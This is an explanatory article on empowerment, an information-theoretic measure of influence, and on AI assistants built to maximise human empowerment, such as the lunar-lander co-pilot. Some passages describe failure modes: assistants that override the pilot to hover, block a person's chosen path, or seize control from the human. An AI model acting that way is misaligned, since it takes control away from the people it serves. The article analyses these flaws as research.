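# Empowerment: measuring human influence as the information capacity between choices and outcomes

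## What empowerment measures and how it is calculated

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over the world around it. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, such as a bacterium, a robot or a person. The measure treats the link between an agent's actions and their later effects as a communication line, and its value is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent could send along that line. An agent whose actions change nothing has an empowerment of zero. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), working on adaptive systems at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the idea in *Empowerment* as a single quantity that might guide any organism or robot, whatever its body.

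Interest in applying empowerment to people is more recent. The designer of an AI assistant rarely knows what a given user wants, so one approach is to build an assistant that leaves its user able to do more, whatever the user's goal turns out to be. This requires a definition of "able to do more" that a computer can evaluate. Researchers who fear that people may gradually lose influence to AI systems also need a measure, because control can erode through many small transfers that nobody remarks on, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Counting a person's options is not enough. Klyubin and colleagues pointed out that several actions can lead to the same result, as when ten buttons all ring the same bell, and that one action can lead to different results on different occasions.

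### A lever and a lamp

For example, a lever might have two positions, up and down. When it works perfectly, up always switches a lamp on and down always switches it off.

The first step is to measure uncertainty about the lamp with entropy, a quantity from Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A lamp that is on nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because a person who guesses "on" is usually right and learns little by looking. A lamp that is always on has an entropy of zero. N equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ N bits, so eight have an entropy of 3 bits.

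Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(lever; lamp) = H(lamp) − H(lamp | lever)

Here H is entropy, and the last term is the uncertainty about the lamp that remains once the lever's position is known. Suppose a person puts the lever up half of the time. With the perfect lever, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the mechanism fails at random and leaves the lamp in the wrong state one time in ten, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information falls to 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits. If the lever has no connection to the lamp, which flickers on and off by chance, knowing its position does not reduce the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

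These figures depend on the person's habits as well as on the mechanism. Someone who puts the perfect lever up three-quarters of the time gets 0.81 bits, and someone who always leaves it up gets none, because the lamp never changes and there is no uncertainty for the lever to remove. Channel capacity removes the dependence on habits. The action-outcome channel is a table that describes the mechanism by giving the probability of each outcome after each action. Its capacity is the largest mutual information possible over all ways of choosing the actions. For the lever, choosing up half of the time is best, so the three capacities match the earlier figures of 1 bit, about 0.53 bits and 0 bits.

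A capacity of 0.53 bits measures how much information the faulty lever can carry per pull over repeated use, not the chance of getting the lamp one wants, which is 90%. Somebody who used the lever to send coded messages could get about 53 reliable yes-or-no answers through in 100 pulls. Swapping which action leads to which outcome does not change the capacity. A lever that always does the opposite of its label has a capacity of 1 bit, the same as one that always follows its label, because its owner can learn to use it backwards.

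Capacity is also a better measure of influence than plain mutual information because mutual information is symmetric. If a person watches a randomly flickering lamp and keeps moving a dead lever to match it, lever and lamp share a full bit of mutual information, though the lever does nothing. Capacity is instead calculated from how the lamp responds when the agent sets the lever without regard to it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their introduction to the subject, *Empowerment*, therefore describe the table as one that an experimenter obtains by intervening on the actions, not merely observing them.

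### The definition of 2005

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv replaced the lever with a sequence of actions and the lamp with the agent's own later perception. For an agent that acts for n steps from time t, the empowerment is

E = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where the A's are the actions, S is what the agent's sensor registers n steps later, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of actions. The number of steps n is the horizon. The agent plays both ends of the telephone line, speaking through its actions and listening through its senses.

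Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment to address a problem in evolution and design. A machine's designer usually writes a separate scoring rule for each task. Nature cannot do that, and death gives only sparse feedback, at the loss of the individual. So they looked for a rule that an individual could follow using local information. A bacterium does better where there is more sugar, a chimpanzee does better with high rank, and a person does better with money in the bank. In each case, the better position lets the agent do more things. The companion paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* summarises the advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

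Their examples were gridworlds, small simulated worlds of square cells. At each step, an agent on an endless grid can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. Nothing is random, so the actions determine the final cell. The term for remaining uncertainty is therefore zero, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final cell, which is greatest when every reachable cell is equally likely. So in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

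With two steps there are 25 possible sequences of actions, but several end in the same cell. Left then right, up then down, and staying put twice all end at the start. The sequences reach 13 different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. (For n steps the number of cells is 2n² + 2n + 1.) In the corner of a walled room, the same two steps reach only 6 cells, and empowerment drops to log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. These values are maximums over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If an agent in the open picked both actions uniformly at random, it would return to its starting cell one time in five, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. To get 3.70 bits, it must pick one of the 13 cells with equal probability and then take a route to it.

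Klyubin and colleagues also calculated empowerment for each cell of a 10 by 10 maze. Over two steps, it ranged from 1.58 bits, for cells from which only 3 cells could be reached, to 3.70 bits. Over ten steps, this local calculation roughly identified the most central cells of the whole maze, as the cells with the highest empowerment tended to have the shortest average distance to all the others. This is encouraging but far from general, and the researchers noted that the match would fail if, for example, a predator entered.

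In 2013, Salge and colleagues presented as a conjecture the idea that this kind of influence prepares an agent for tasks it does not yet know. They noted that an agent that seeks high empowerment will never seek out a goal in a place with few options. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves part of the conjecture. In worlds with finitely many states, a state's empowerment guarantees a minimum for how well an agent there can adapt once it learns the reward, provided that the possible rewards do not favour some directions over others. The guarantee fails in continuous worlds, where a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still offer almost no advantage in adapting.

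### Finding the maximum when actions are unreliable

When actions have random outcomes, counting reachable states no longer works, because a state the agent reaches once in a hundred attempts should not count as much as one it reaches every time. The distribution of actions that gives the maximum is also not obvious and has to be searched for. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972.

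A door with a stiff latch illustrates how empowerment works. The agent can either wait, which leaves the door shut, or push, which opens it half of the time.

The calculation starts from a guess, usually that all actions are equally likely, which here means a probability of one half each for waiting and pushing. The door then ends up shut with probability 0.75 and open with probability 0.25. Each action gets a score for how distinctive its effects are. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability after that action and its overall probability, averaged over the outcomes the action can produce. Waiting scores log₂(1 / 0.75) = 0.415. Pushing scores ½ log₂(0.5 / 0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.208. The average of the two scores, weighted by the actions' probabilities, is the mutual information under the current guess, 0.311 bits.

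The next step improves the action probabilities by multiplying each one by 2 raised to the power of its action's score, then rescaling them so that they add up to one. The probability of waiting rises to 0.536 and that of pushing falls to 0.464. The calculation then repeats with these new probabilities.

| Round | Probability of waiting | Probability of pushing | Score of waiting | Score of pushing | Mutual information (bits) |
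|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The rounds converge on 0.322 bits, which is the empowerment of an agent in front of this door. Both actions then have the same score, so shifting probability from one to the other cannot increase the information. The best mixture favours waiting because its result is certain. In practice, a program stops when the estimate changes by less than a small threshold. The starting guess should give every action a probability above zero, because each round multiplies the previous probabilities and a zero would stay zero.

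The method is fast and very accurate on small tables. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran it on 50,000 randomly generated channels, each with eight actions and five outcomes. They checked 150 of these against an independent program, and the results agreed to about a ten-billionth of a bit.

The algorithm becomes impractical in large worlds because the table needs a row for every sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions there are 25 sequences over two steps, almost ten million over ten, and about 95 trillion over twenty. Each row has an entry for every state that might follow, and each round of the algorithm goes through every entry. If positions and speeds vary continuously, as they do for a robot, the sums become integrals. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, report that programs at the time estimated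 these integrals by drawing random samples, adjusted the probabilities of the actions, and repeated, which took too much computation for use on a moving robot. Exact formulas do not help much because, according to *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020), the capacity of a continuous channel is known only in a few special cases, such as a linear system with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise.

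Researchers therefore approximate empowerment. Karl and colleagues assumed Gaussian distributions throughout, which replaces integrals that are slow to compute with short formulas. On a simulated pendulum, their estimate was highest, as hoped, when the pendulum was balanced upright. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) uses a discrete world without chance and considers only a sparse sample of action sequences. This was much faster but made the agent's decisions somewhat random. However, Ji and colleagues know of no earlier work that maximises empowerment at scale in continuous worlds with many dimensions, and their own experiments use small worlds.

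### The choices behind the number

The formula leaves several things open, and the result can change a great deal with each of them.

Calculating empowerment requires choosing an outcome variable, the part of the later world that counts. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv considered turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same outcome if only the visible page counts, but different outcomes if the feeling in the hands also counts. Their definition counts only what the agent itself can perceive. A neurosurgeon may know that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect of it.

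The same group's experiment with a box shows how this choice changes empowerment. The agent has a horizon of five steps on an open grid, with a box that it can push. If its sensor registers only its own position, empowerment is log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits, wherever the agent stands, the same as without the box. If the sensor also registers the box's position, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, which corresponds to roughly 220 combinations of the two positions, even though the agent can do the same things in both cases. The choice does not have to match a creature's actual senses. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for instance, the modeller picks the components of the future state that the agent should control and leaves the rest out of the calculation.

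The horizon matters almost as much. Over a single step, an agent in a closed cell with walls one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field, and a pushable box six steps away does not affect a five-step calculation. The horizon can also be too long. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent with 100 steps can get from any cell to any other, so every cell has the same value, log₂ 100 or about 6.64 bits, and the measure no longer separates good positions from bad ones. An overly rich sensor has a similar effect. If it records every past action, the agent can tell all its action sequences apart, and its empowerment is again the same everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful and well informed that every situation is alike to them.

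Noise lowers empowerment, as the faulty lever shows, but in continuous worlds some noise is needed to keep it finite. An agent that could place an object and read its position with unlimited precision could encode unlimited information in that position. Modellers therefore add noise to the sensor, and the amount they add determines how small a difference still counts as a different outcome. Readers need to know that amount to interpret a figure such as 4 bits for a robot arm.

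Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its situation. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the lever works normally or in reverse. A person who does not know the result has no influence over the lamp, because moving the lever up is equally likely to turn the lamp on or off. Knowing the result gives them a full bit of influence. *Active Inference* (2026) makes a related distinction between objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities of the world, and subjective empowerment, which uses the probabilities the agent believes in. Someone with mistaken beliefs about the world can have high empowerment by one measure and low empowerment by the other.

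### Plans made in advance and plans that react

The 2005 definition is the open-loop version, which assumes the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions before the first step. In the closed-loop version, the agent can watch what happens and adjust.

The lever with the morning coin toss shows how much reacting between moves can matter. Suppose a person who doesn't know the result of the toss gets two moves, and only the state of the lamp after the second one counts. If she must fix both moves in advance, the lamp is equally likely to end on or off whatever she chooses, so her empowerment is zero. If she can react, she can move the lever once, see what the lamp does, work out that day's wiring, and then set the lamp as she pleases, so her empowerment is 1 bit.

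When actions depend on earlier outcomes, however, mutual information mixes the agent's influence on the world with the world's influence on the agent. Directed information separates them. At each step, it measures how much information the actions so far give about the new outcome beyond what the earlier outcomes already gave, and it adds up these amounts over all steps. Permuter, in *FSCs with and without feedback via directed information*, gives the example of an agent that only copies. The outcomes are random, like repeated coin tosses, and each action repeats the outcome just before it. Over 100 steps, the actions and outcomes share 99 bits of mutual information. The directed information from actions to outcomes is zero, as it should be, because the agent has no effect on the outcomes.

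*Directed Information* by Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) traces the concept to work by Marko in the 1960s and, in its present form, to Massey in 1990, and says it is mainly used to find the capacity of channels with feedback. Capdepuy's Hertfordshire doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), applied it to empowerment. The closed-loop definition replaces mutual information with directed information and maximizes it over all the ways the agent could respond to what it sees.

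Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, treat this as the right starting point and use the fact that total mutual information splits exactly into the part that runs from the agent to the world and the part that runs back. They call the agent's capacity to be shaped by what it observes its plasticity. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment over it, and that the agent's empowerment and plasticity can be in tension.

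When computed over everything that happens along the way, the closed-loop value is never lower than the open-loop value. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that the closed-loop maximum also considers plans that ignore all feedback, and for those plans directed information equals mutual information. It is less clear how large the difference is in practice. In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected it to be small in most scenarios and the extra computation to be considerable, which is largely why early work used the open-loop version. A small difference seems plausible for mazes but is harder to believe for a person at a keyboard, who reacts to nearly everything on the screen.

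### Influence available and influence used

Empowerment measures what an agent could do. Salge and colleagues (2014) stress that the distribution of actions that attains the capacity does not describe how the agent behaves. For the stiff door, waiting 60% of the time and pushing 40% attains the maximum, but this would open the door 20% of the time, which nobody wants. The mixture only serves to calculate how much influence the door allows. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the interface between a body and its surroundings, and actual behaviour may fall short of it.

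Effective empowerment measures the influence that shows up in an agent's actual behaviour. It is the mutual information between the agent's actions and later states under the policy it follows, where a policy is the rule that gives its actions, or their probabilities, in each state. The definition does not include a maximum. Capdepuy called this quantity actualised empowerment, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it on-policy empowerment. As in the lever and lamp example, it equals the entropy of the later state minus the entropy that remains once the action is known. An agent therefore scores highly when its behaviour leads to many different futures and each action has a predictable effect.

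Ji and colleagues use a hiker to explain the difference between empowerment and effective empowerment. A hiker who stays at the peak has high empowerment because any of the trails down is available, while one who keeps setting off down different trails has high effective empowerment. Maximising the two produces opposite behaviour, yet they are often confused. Ji and colleagues observe that many methods for teaching robots a repertoire of skills refer to empowerment in their motivation but maximise effective empowerment, mainly because it is the one that programs can estimate in complicated worlds.

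Effective empowerment is an odd measure of a person's influence because it can be zero even when she always gets the outcome she wants. If the owner of the perfect lever likes the light on and always puts the lever up, her empowerment is 1 bit, but her effective empowerment is zero because her actions never vary. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the general point that anyone who pursues a known goal by a fixed rule generates no directed information. Effective empowerment measures only the variation in actions that carries through to the outcome. If a succession of people use the same lever and half of them like the dark, their actions vary and effective empowerment rises to 1 bit.

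Effective empowerment can therefore be low either because the lever is broken or because its owner consistently prefers the same position. Records of her behaviour are not enough to distinguish these cases if she has never moved the lever down. Empowerment differs between them, but calculating it requires knowing what the lamp would have done if she had moved the lever down.

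## A co-pilot for a simulated spacecraft: assistance without knowing the goal

In early work on empowerment, each agent tries to increase its own influence. An assistant can instead calculate the influence of the person it serves, and choose the action that leaves that person with the most influence.

### Game companions and robot servants

Computer games supplied an early trial. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, set out to design a computer-controlled companion that could support a player in any game, even one whose rules change, without a programmer scripting its behaviour. Each turn, the companion picks the action with the highest expected score, looking two moves ahead:

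score = 0.5 × (player's empowerment) + 0.2 × (companion's empowerment) + 0.3 × (transfer empowerment)

Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from one party's actions to another's perceptions, here from the companion's to the player's. The player's empowerment has the largest weight because the companion's main duty is to keep the player alive and able to act. The companion's own empowerment matters because the companion must survive to help. Transfer empowerment keeps it near enough to be useful. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of a room when the player left, because a narrow corridor offers few moves. With a weight of at least 0.3 on transfer empowerment, the companion followed the player through the corridor.

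The designers tried the formula in a small dungeon game. When an enemy was about to kill the player, the companion shot the enemy, even if that enemy posed no danger to the companion. When enemies threatened both of them and the player could survive a hit, the companion dodged first and then came to the player's aid. When the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself.

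Guckelsberger and colleagues had to fix two faults in the companion. Characters in most games act at full strength until their health reaches zero, so a companion looking two moves ahead did not respond to attacks that would take longer to kill the player. The researchers therefore made a character's actions fail more often as its health fell, so that any injury lowered empowerment at once. The companion also avoided the player's line of fire, because its model treated the player shooting it as no less likely than any other move. They fixed this by leaving such moves out of the forecast. The evidence is qualitative. The researchers describe what happened in scenarios they built themselves, and they left tests with human players for later.

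Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the idea to robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to avoid harming people or letting them come to harm, to obey them, and to protect itself. Robots can't reliably interpret words like "harm", so Salge and Polani matched each law with a quantity. The robot's own empowerment represents self-protection, since it falls to zero if the robot breaks down. The human's empowerment represents protection from harm. Transfer empowerment from the human's actions to the robot's sensors represents obedience; for the game companion, it was measured in the opposite direction.

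Their reasons for reversing the direction are relevant to any assistant. A robot can raise human-to-robot transfer empowerment by responding consistently to what the human does, which lets the human learn to direct it by gesture. In the other direction, the human would have to respond consistently to the robot. Control over a shared part of the world is also limited, and if one party fully controls it, the other has no control. A robot that maximised its own influence over the human would therefore gain by taking control away from the human.

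In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's path but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, though only if the person is close enough to walk past it within the horizon. The robot needs a model of what the person can do and perceive, which Salge and Polani admit is not trivial. They found no obvious way to weight the three quantities. Strictly ranking human empowerment first fails because some tiny gain in it is nearly always available, so the other two would never affect the robot's choice. They conjecture that with a long enough horizon human empowerment alone would be enough, since a robot that breaks down or ignores instructions leaves its owner with fewer options later.

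### An assistant that does not guess

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned these proposals into a learned assistant and tested it with people, which they believe nobody had done before. (AvE stands for "Assistance via Empowerment".) Their assistant learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. The reward has two parts:

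total reward = original reward + c × (the human's empowerment)

The original reward covers anything not specific to the human's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The coefficient c sets the weight on the human's empowerment.

The usual alternative is goal inference. The assistant starts with a list of goals the person might have, updates the probability of each as it watches what the person does, and helps with the most likely one. This works badly if the true goal is missing from the list, or if the person does not act as the assistant's model expects. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that infers goals may guess B and open that. A robot that maximises empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person cannot fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

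They also want the person to remain the one who acts. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could carry the person to the other end or clear a path. Either way the person can reach the other end, but only the cleared path lets them go somewhere else instead.

### Variance in place of capacity

Calculating empowerment at every moment of a game with continuous positions and speeds was too slow for training alongside a human player. Counting the end states of a sample of action sequences, the shortcut for discrete worlds, does not help because almost every end state in a continuous world is different. Du and colleagues therefore measured how spread out the end states are. Their program simulates random action sequences from the current state and calculates the variance of their end states, which replaces empowerment in the reward.

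As a check, they compared the two quantities on a simulated pendulum. Both are highest when the pendulum is upright and low when it has too little energy to swing over the top. However, variance and capacity can rank agents differently. An agent on a line that can reach only the points −10 and +10 has 1 bit of empowerment, and its end points have a variance of 100 if it reaches each half of the time. An agent that can reach all eleven whole numbers from −5 to +5 has 3.46 bits, but its end points have a variance of only 10 if they are equally likely.

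Noise causes a more serious error, because a lander thrown about by gusts of wind has widely scattered end points but its pilot has very little control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-in assumes the noise is weak and equally strong everywhere. In a published review of *AvE* (2020), a NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a wheelchair that tries to empower its user. Jaywalking has many possible outcomes, while a pedestrian crossing almost always leads to the other side of the road, so a wheelchair that maximised variance would favour jaywalking.

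The published pseudocode also pools all the coordinates of the end points into one list before taking the variance. If ten simulations all end at the same point, 0 across and 10 up, the list alternates between 0 and 10 and has a variance of 25, although the end points have no spread. A program that follows the pseudocode literally would therefore give a lander near the centre line extra reward just for being high up.

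### Blocks on a grid

The first test uses a gridworld in which a simulated person heads straight for a goal cell but is obstructed by blocks too heavy for the person to move. The assistant can observe the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it can move a block to any free neighbouring cell. The person starts either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on each of the four sides. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. Because the world is small, they could estimate empowerment directly from the number of distinct states that 1,000 sampled sequences reached.

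| Assistant | Success from corner | Mean steps | Success from centre | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Variance stand-in | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
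| Assistant told the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and nothing changed until time ran out. The empowerment assistant would move that block, because that gives the person another cell to step into. It was reliable but slow. From the centre, the person took two and a half times as many steps with it as with an assistant that knew the goal. The step counts exclude failed trials, so the 2.27 steps for goal inference cover only the half of trials that succeeded.

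The comparison somewhat favors empowerment. A person who stops next to a block gives a strong hint about what lies under it, and a better goal-inference program would use that hint. Another reviewer noted that in the paper's test worlds, having more reachable states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. In the gridworld, the person never has to go somewhere with few options.

### Landing the spacecraft

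The second test is Lunar Lander, a standard reinforcement learning game. The player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags, whose position changes from game to game. People find it very hard. It suits the theory because, in 2013 experiments by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith that Salge and Polani cite, people found a control task frustrating when their empowerment was low and performed better when it was high.

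The co-pilot shares the controls. It earns a reward for landing at the right place, but it cannot observe where that is, and its only evidence is the pilot's last 20 inputs. Du and colleagues trained a baseline with this reward alone and another version with the variance bonus added. They computed the bonus from ten random simulated flights at each state.

They began with simulated pilots, which they made by impairing a competent program that landed 58.2% of the time on its own. They tried values of c from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. The figures below are the number of successful landings in 100 games with the best co-pilot of each kind, averaged over ten training runs.

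| Simulated pilot | Alone | Co-pilot without bonus | Co-pilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main engine | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that made random mistakes, while the baseline co-pilot made that pilot slightly worse. It made no real difference to the pilot that kept repeating itself.

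Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then played 25 practice games, followed by 50 games with each co-pilot, without being told how the two differed. Half the group started with each co-pilot, to balance out any improvement with practice. Both co-pilots had already trained for 500 games with the simulated pilot that repeats itself, and they kept training as the person played. People landed successfully 17% of the time with the baseline co-pilot and 33% of the time with the one with the bonus (p < 0.0001). One reviewer doubted that 50 games could teach the co-pilot much after 500, so the gain may come mostly from the earlier training.

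The study had no condition in which people flew alone. Du and colleagues also report no crash rates, so a failed game might have ended in a crash, a flight off the screen or a hover until time ran out. Later studies separate these outcomes. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) has a category called "float" for games that end in neither success nor a crash. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people landed at the target 14% of the time alone and 68.2% of the time with a co-pilot. That co-pilot cut crashes to 3.6%, and the other 28.2% of games ended in a timeout or a landing in the wrong place. A system that intervened selectively raised success to 91.7%.

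People's opinions of the empowerment co-pilot were less clear than their scores. They agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale), and this difference remained significant after correcting for the number of questions asked. They also agreed more strongly that they had enough control over the lander (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after the correction, which is a weak result for a method meant to increase people's control. The co-pilot steadied and slowed the craft, but participants' comments suggest that they lost some control of the side thrusters as a result.

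### When the goal has few options

Landing reduces a craft's options, because it can reach far fewer positions within a short horizon from the ground than from the air. An assistant that maximises reachable futures may therefore get more reward by keeping its pilot in the air.

The problem is general. Suppose a person stands in a large room, right outside the opening of a dead-end corridor one cell wide and three cells long. She can reach 11 cells in two steps, so her empowerment is 3.46 bits. At the far end of the corridor she could reach only 3 cells, or 1.58 bits. If an assistant blocks the opening, she can still reach 9 cells, or 3.17 bits. So if she is about to walk to the end and sit down, the assistant keeps her empowerment higher by blocking her way.

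*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), a sequel to the companion work that reverses the formula to create enemies, states that the approach should work in games where progress towards a goal also brings more options. Most games are like this, since players collect weapons, tools and money. But landing a spacecraft achieves a goal without bringing more options, as does spending savings on a holiday or signing a long lease.

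Salge and Polani describe an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff but does not jump. That is prudent for an agent looking after itself. An assistant that applies the same rule to a person would protect her option to jump and then stop her from jumping. She would sometimes want this, but the assistant cannot tell a fatal fall from a landing if both leave her with few places to go.

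Du and colleagues found in their experiment that when c was too high, the co-pilot tended to override the pilot and hover. At lower values, the landing reward prevents this. Suppose a landing earns 100 points and hovering yields a variance of 1 per step over a game of 1,000 steps. Hovering for the whole game adds only 1 point at c = 0.001, so landing is far better, but it adds 1,000 points at c = 1, so the co-pilot does better by never landing.

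The coefficient c thus weighs empowerment against the landing reward, not against the pilot's wishes. A separate rule protects the pilot's control. The co-pilot builds on a 2018 system by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, which overrides the pilot only when the estimated long-run reward of the pilot's input falls a set margin below that of the best action. But if the estimate includes the empowerment bonus, a higher c makes every command to descend look worse, so the co-pilot overrides more of them.

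At c = 0.001 the co-pilot works in practice despite the objection, since people landed about twice as often with the bonus as without it. But the result gives only limited support for assistance without goals. The designers knew that every pilot wanted to land, included landing in the reward, and chose c by counting landings. The co-pilot was not told where the pilot wanted to land, but it could partly infer the location from the pilot's last 20 inputs. One reviewer asked why the reward included landing at all if the method was not already a mixture of goal-agnostic and goal-directed help. If the designer of an assistant did not know what kind of goal a person had, there would be no landings to count, and the designer could not tell whether a given c was too high.

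Assistants that infer goals do the opposite near the end of a task. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), a study of 28 people and 560 landings, the assistant helped more as the drone approached the platform and the assistant's confidence in the target grew, and eased off only in the last 0.3 metres. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid as future work, which seems sensible. It would keep the person's options open while her goal is unclear and help her give them up once it is clear. The difficult part would be recognising when she has committed to a goal, which requires some of the inference that the empowerment method was meant to avoid.

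A longer horizon would remove some cases. A lander with limited fuel cannot hover forever, and a pilot who lands safely can fly again, so over a long enough horizon landing leaves more futures open than staying up. It would not help when a person wants to stay in the dead-end corridor or spend money rather than save it. Salge and Polani consider their version best suited to preventing obstruction and immediate harm, since a robot would need a far longer horizon to accept restrictions now for later benefits.

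## Learning to help in gridworlds and a cooperative cooking game

Du and colleagues' co-pilot needed a simulator to try out random flights from each state, and it was rewarded for scattered end points whether or not the pilot had caused them. The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) needs no simulator and instead learns from experience which futures tend to follow which of the person's actions. It also maximises a different quantity, effective empowerment, because it can learn from experience only how the person does behave, not what she could achieve by behaving differently.

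For an assistant and a person who act in the same world, they define it as

E = Σ γᵗ × I(person's action at step t ; later state | state at step t)

The sum runs over all steps t. The later state is the state of the world after a random number of steps, with a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each one, so it is about ten steps ahead on average when γ = 0.9. The same γ gives earlier influence more weight than later influence.

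### The distance between futures

Suppose a person in a kitchen can turn left towards the stove or right towards the sink, but the floor is so cluttered that she ends up in the wrong place 40% of the time. Each action has its own distribution over futures. She ends up at the stove with probability 0.6 after turning left and 0.4 after turning right. If an assistant clears the floor and cuts her errors to 10%, these probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1.

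Each of the person's two actions is a point on a line from 0 to 1 that shows the probability of ending up at the stove. Clearing the floor moves the points apart, from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.1 and 0.9. With three possible futures, the line becomes a triangle. Each corner represents one future happening for certain, and each action is a point inside the triangle. The person can also choose randomly among her actions, which gives her every point between them. An assistant that increases her influence stretches the region these points cover.

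Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence from one distribution to another, which is the average of log₂(p/q) over outcomes drawn from the first, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second give to an outcome. Mutual information is the average distance from each action's distribution to the overall distribution, weighted by how often the person takes each action. If she turns left half the time, the overall distribution gives each place a probability of 0.5, and the mutual information is 0.029 bits with the clutter and 0.531 bits without it.

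Myers and colleagues state that mutual information equals the distance from the overall outcome distribution to that of the farthest action. This is true only if the person chooses her actions with the probabilities that maximise the information. Ji and colleagues cover that case when they prove that empowerment is the radius of the region of reachable distributions. With other probabilities, the distance can be much larger than the mutual information. If she turns left 95% of the time on the clear floor, the distribution for turning right lies 2.1 bits from the overall one, but the mutual information is only 0.115 bits.

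### Matching futures to actions

An assistant in a complicated world does not have these probabilities, and estimating the probability of every future state directly is very hard when a state is, for example, an image. Myers and colleagues use contrastive learning, which trains a program to tell true pairs from false ones. The program receives a batch of moments from past episodes, each paired with a later state from the same episode, and learns to pick each moment's own later state from all those in the batch.

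One neural network turns the current state and both parties' actions into a list of numbers, and another turns a future state into a list of the same length. The score of a pair is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training raises the scores of true pairs relative to false ones. Suppose a batch holds two moments from the cleared kitchen. In one, the person turned left and ended at the stove, and in the other, she turned right and ended at the sink. The best possible program would assign a 90% probability to the stove belonging with turning left, compared with only 60% in the cluttered kitchen.

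With enough training, the score of a future approaches the logarithm of its probability after that action divided by its probability in general, plus a constant. This is not yet influence, because a person who is already standing by the stove will probably be near it later whatever she does. A third network therefore scores the same future without seeing the person's action. Subtracting its score from the first one leaves

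log₂ (probability of the future given her action / probability of the future without knowing her action)

again up to a constant, which does not affect which behaviour is best for the assistant.

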